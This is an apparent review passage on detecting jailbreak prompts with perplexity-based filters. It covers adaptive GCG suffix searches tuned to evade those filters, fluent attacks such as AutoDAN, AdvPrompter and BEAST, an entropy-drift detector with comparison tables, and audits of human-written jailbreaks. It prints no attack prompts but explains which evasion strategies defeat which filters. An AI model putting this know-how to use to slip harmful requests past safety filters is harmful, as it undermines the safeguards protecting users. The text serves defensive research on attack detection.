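GCG scores a suffix only on the answer it produces, but an attacker who knows about a perplexity filter can change how the search scores suffixes. Jain and colleagues tried this in 2023, in the same study where they measured false alarms. They first tested standard GCG prompts against five chat models. The windowed filter stopped essentially all of the prompts, and the plain filter let through 1% for one model and none for the other four.

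They then added low perplexity as a second goal for the search and varied its weight. With enough weight on this goal, the new prompts got past the plain filter almost every time, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At that weight, the attack had lost most of its effectiveness and succeeded about as often as the same harmful requests with no suffix. At higher weights, it succeeded less often than those requests did.

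One variant with a shorter suffix did better. It succeeded 52% of the time, and 32% of its prompts passed the windowed filter. If success and evasion were independent, about 17% of attempts would have both succeeded and passed the filter. The real figure may be lower, since the two goals conflicted.

This surprised Jain and colleagues, because attackers had repeatedly beaten similar detectors in image recognition. An image has many pixel values that can each shift slightly, which gives a search room to fool the model and evade the detector at once. A search over suffixes has less room because a suffix has only a few tokens, and changing one replaces a whole piece of a word. They limited their conclusion to "currently available optimizers", leaving open whether fluent attacks were hard to find or GCG was just bad at finding them.

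### The Purple Problem

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*. They replaced harmful content with a toy rule that the model must never produce the word "purple", so there could be no dispute about whether an attack worked. They trained three small models to follow the rule and put a perplexity filter modeled on Alon and Kamfonas's in front of them.

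The protected models never broke the rule when attacked with ordinary GCG suffixes. Kim and colleagues then adapted the prompts to the filter, and the share that the defense withstood fell to 24.2% for Llama 2, 6.7% for Vicuna and zero for a version of the original Llama. Almost all the adapted prompts had lower perplexity than any of the natural prompts.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Jain and colleagues' search had to make the suffix itself more fluent, which made it less effective. Kim and colleagues exploited the averaging in whole-prompt perplexity, so their suffixes could stay as odd as before and remain effective. A windowed filter would probably have caught many of these prompts, but Kim and colleagues didn't test one.

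Kim and colleagues also write that no classifier based on perplexity or length could stop their attack. Their evidence is weaker for length than for perplexity. The adapted prompts were much longer than the natural questions, so a classifier trained on both might have learned to separate them by length. But it would then also have flagged long, fluent prompts that are harmless, as NVIDIA's length-to-perplexity check does.

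### Suffixes built to be fluent

Later attacks dealt with the problem Jain and colleagues had run into by changing how the search produces text. Two unrelated methods from 2024 are called AutoDAN. Zhu and colleagues' method writes a suffix from left to right, choosing each token for both its effect on the model and its readability. Liu and colleagues' method uses a genetic algorithm, which recombines the most promising prompts over many rounds. AdvPrompter trains a smaller language model to write the suffixes, and BEAST extends several candidate suffixes in parallel and keeps the best.

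A perplexity filter with a lax threshold doesn't stop jailbreaks that read like ordinary text. *SelfGrader* (2026) tested one in front of Llama 3, and it let through every AutoDAN prompt, every human-written jailbreak and every prompt from three other attacks, which split up the request, translate it or spread it over a conversation. It even let through 62% of the GCG prompts. Wang and colleagues reported the same percentage a year earlier, so the two tests may share a set-up and probably shouldn't count as independent evidence.

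A prompt that gets past the filter must still jailbreak the model. Without a filter, AutoDAN succeeded against this model 2% of the time and GCG 13%. The filter lowered GCG's rate to 10% and left AutoDAN's unchanged.

### A test that takes plain perplexity away

Alshaalan and Rodrigues investigated what signals remain when an attack's overall perplexity looks normal. They assembled 1,012 harmful requests with machine-generated suffixes: 312 from AdvPrompter, 100 from BEAST, and 200 each from GCG and the two AutoDANs. They also chose 1,012 benign prompts, half from a multilingual question set and half from a general instruction collection, to match the perplexity distribution of the attacks from AdvPrompter, BEAST and Zhu's AutoDAN.

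On LLaMA-2-7B, plain perplexity had an AUROC of 0.46, meaning that a randomly chosen attack scored above a randomly chosen benign prompt 46% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5, and the AUROC on the five other models was between 0.49 and 0.51. The matching removes plain perplexity's advantage by design, so these numbers don't measure how well a plain filter would work on a chatbot's usual traffic, where benign prompts may well have lower perplexity than the attacks.

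The 0.46 is slightly surprising. The matched attacks make up 612 of the 1,012 and should average about 0.5, so the other 400 must average about 0.4 to bring the overall figure down to 0.46. Half of those 400 are GCG prompts, which normally score high, so Liu's AutoDAN prompts must have had lower perplexity than most of the benign prompts.

The other measure in the study is F1, which gives precision and recall equal weight:

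F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP)

With equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, a detector that flags everything scores 0.67, so that is the baseline for judging the other detectors. Plain perplexity scored exactly 0.67 on all six models.

### The entropy-drift detector

Alshaalan and Rodrigues propose a detector based on entropy. Perplexity depends on the token that actually came next, while entropy measures how uncertain the model was beforehand:

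H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p(v) is the probability that v comes next. Entropy is zero if the model is certain, and about 2.3 if it considers ten tokens equally likely. An attacker who wants a suffix to be both effective and fluent needs places where many different tokens would sound natural, and those are places with high entropy. The detector looks for a lasting rise, in four steps:

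1. It computes the entropy at each token of the chatbot's system prompt. The median becomes the normal level, and the typical distance from the median becomes the normal spread.
2. For each token of the user's message, it subtracts the normal level from the entropy and divides by the normal spread. The result, Z, is positive when the model is more uncertain than usual.
3. It adds each Z to a running total, which restarts from zero whenever it would turn negative: Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ).
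4. It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. The last point at which W was zero gives an estimate of where the suffix began.

Suppose the normal level is 2 and the spread is 0.5. A single token with an entropy of 4 adds 4 to the total, but two tokens with an entropy of 1 bring the total back to zero. A suffix whose tokens each have an entropy of 2.75 adds only 1.5 per token, but after thirty tokens the total is 45. That would exceed 43.9, the threshold that Alshaalan and Rodrigues use to illustrate the method on LLaMA-2-7B.

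They compared the detector with windowed perplexity filters using five window sizes, and report the best size for each model.

| Model | Plain perplexity, AUROC | Best windowed filter, F1 | Best windowed filter, AUROC | Entropy drift, F1 | Entropy drift, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
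| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The windowed results show that fluency is a matter of degree. The windowed filter's AUROC is between 0.77 and 0.91, well above chance, on a test where whole-prompt perplexity does almost no better than chance. Many of these suffixes must contain short stretches to which a language model assigns low probability, even if the prompt as a whole looks normal. Some wouldn't read as ordinary prose to a person either. One AdvPrompter suffix on the researchers' poster includes part of an image link, though the windowed filter missed that suffix and only the drift detector caught it.

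### How good is 0.82?

On LLaMA-2-7B, the drift detector had an F1 score of 0.82, and about 80% of the prompts it flagged were attacks. Together, these figures imply that it caught roughly 85% of the attacks and flagged about 22% of the benign prompts. The same calculation for the best windowed filter gives 84% and 42%. The benign prompts were deliberately difficult, and both thresholds were tuned for a test in which half the prompts are attacks. Even so, these false-alarm rates are too high for either detector to be used to refuse requests.

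The running total matters more than the use of entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept the running total but replaced entropy with each token's negative log probability, the quantity that perplexity averages, F1 on LLaMA-2-7B rose from 0.82 to 0.87. With a window of one token instead of the running total, F1 was 0.73 for log probability and 0.70 for entropy. So the token probabilities that Alon and Kamfonas used contain useful information about fluent attacks, but averaging them over the whole prompt loses much of it. Alshaalan and Rodrigues still preferred entropy because the system prompt gives it a natural baseline.

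The drift detector also lost its F1 lead in another test, in which they set the threshold without one type of attack and then measured detection of that type. With the standard settings, its average F1 was between 0.45 and 0.49, depending on how many attack types they included, and the best windowed filter's was 0.01 to 0.02 higher. These scores are low partly because each test had far more benign prompts than attacks, so they aren't comparable with the 0.82. The test matters because developers can't tune a threshold on attacks that don't exist yet.

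The detector did better as a first stage that decides which prompts to send to LLaMA Guard, a language model trained to judge whether text is safe. Alshaalan and Rodrigues simulated a stream of 17,297 prompts, 724 of them attacks. With the first version of LLaMA Guard, the detector avoided 42.2% of the calls with no loss in F1. The best windowed filter avoided 18.2%, and plain perplexity avoided eight calls. They picked the thresholds using results on this same stream, so the savings on new traffic could be smaller.

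### Marking tokens and counting pairs

*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps closer to the original idea but classifies each token instead of the whole prompt. An improbable token counts as more suspicious if its neighbors are suspicious too, so a rare surname in an ordinary sentence has less effect than a run of strange tokens. The output can be a heatmap of the prompt, which would let a reviewer see which tokens caused a flag. The method still depends on the suffix containing improbable tokens, so it is less likely to detect a fluent one.

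A developer can easily inspect the decisions of the token-pair filter from *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* by looking up which pairs in a flagged prompt are rare. But the filter scores each token based only on the token before it, so a suffix made of common pairs would look like ordinary text even if it made no sense as a whole.

### Jailbreaks written by people

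Human-written jailbreaks, such as role-play scenarios, need no improbable text. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 of these prompts, most from public sources such as Reddit, Discord and GitHub, and tested six defenses on them. Their perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks.

The 3,000 records are the same 100 prompts repeated for six models and five thresholds, so they amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. A prompt that doesn't exceed the lowest threshold can't exceed the four higher ones. It is safer to treat the result as zero prompts caught out of 100. A filter that catches 3% of such prompts would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching none in a sample of that size.

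The filter also differed from Alon and Kamfonas's two-feature classifier in that it applied a rule based on token ratios within a sliding window of ten tokens and did not use prompt length. This probably matters little here, since the two-feature classifier caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks in its own test.

In their audit, Pratap and colleagues write that 803 records were "filtered through the token-ratio heuristic" without any signal above the threshold, which could mean that the rule blocked them or that it let them pass. The success rates are also hard to explain. Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 24% of the prompts without a defense and 11% with the filter, while Google's Gemma 4 went from 0% to 5%. A filter that never fires can't change a model's answers, so at least some of these changes must come from variation between runs or in the automated grading.

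Pratap and colleagues also claim that the jailbreaks had lower perplexity than the average benign prompt, so no threshold could catch them without rejecting most harmless traffic. This is plausible for long, well-written role-play prompts. However, they did not test the filter on benign traffic, so the audit does not show how many harmless prompts a stricter threshold would reject. Its main finding confirms what Alon and Kamfonas had already stated, that their method does not detect jailbreaks written by people.
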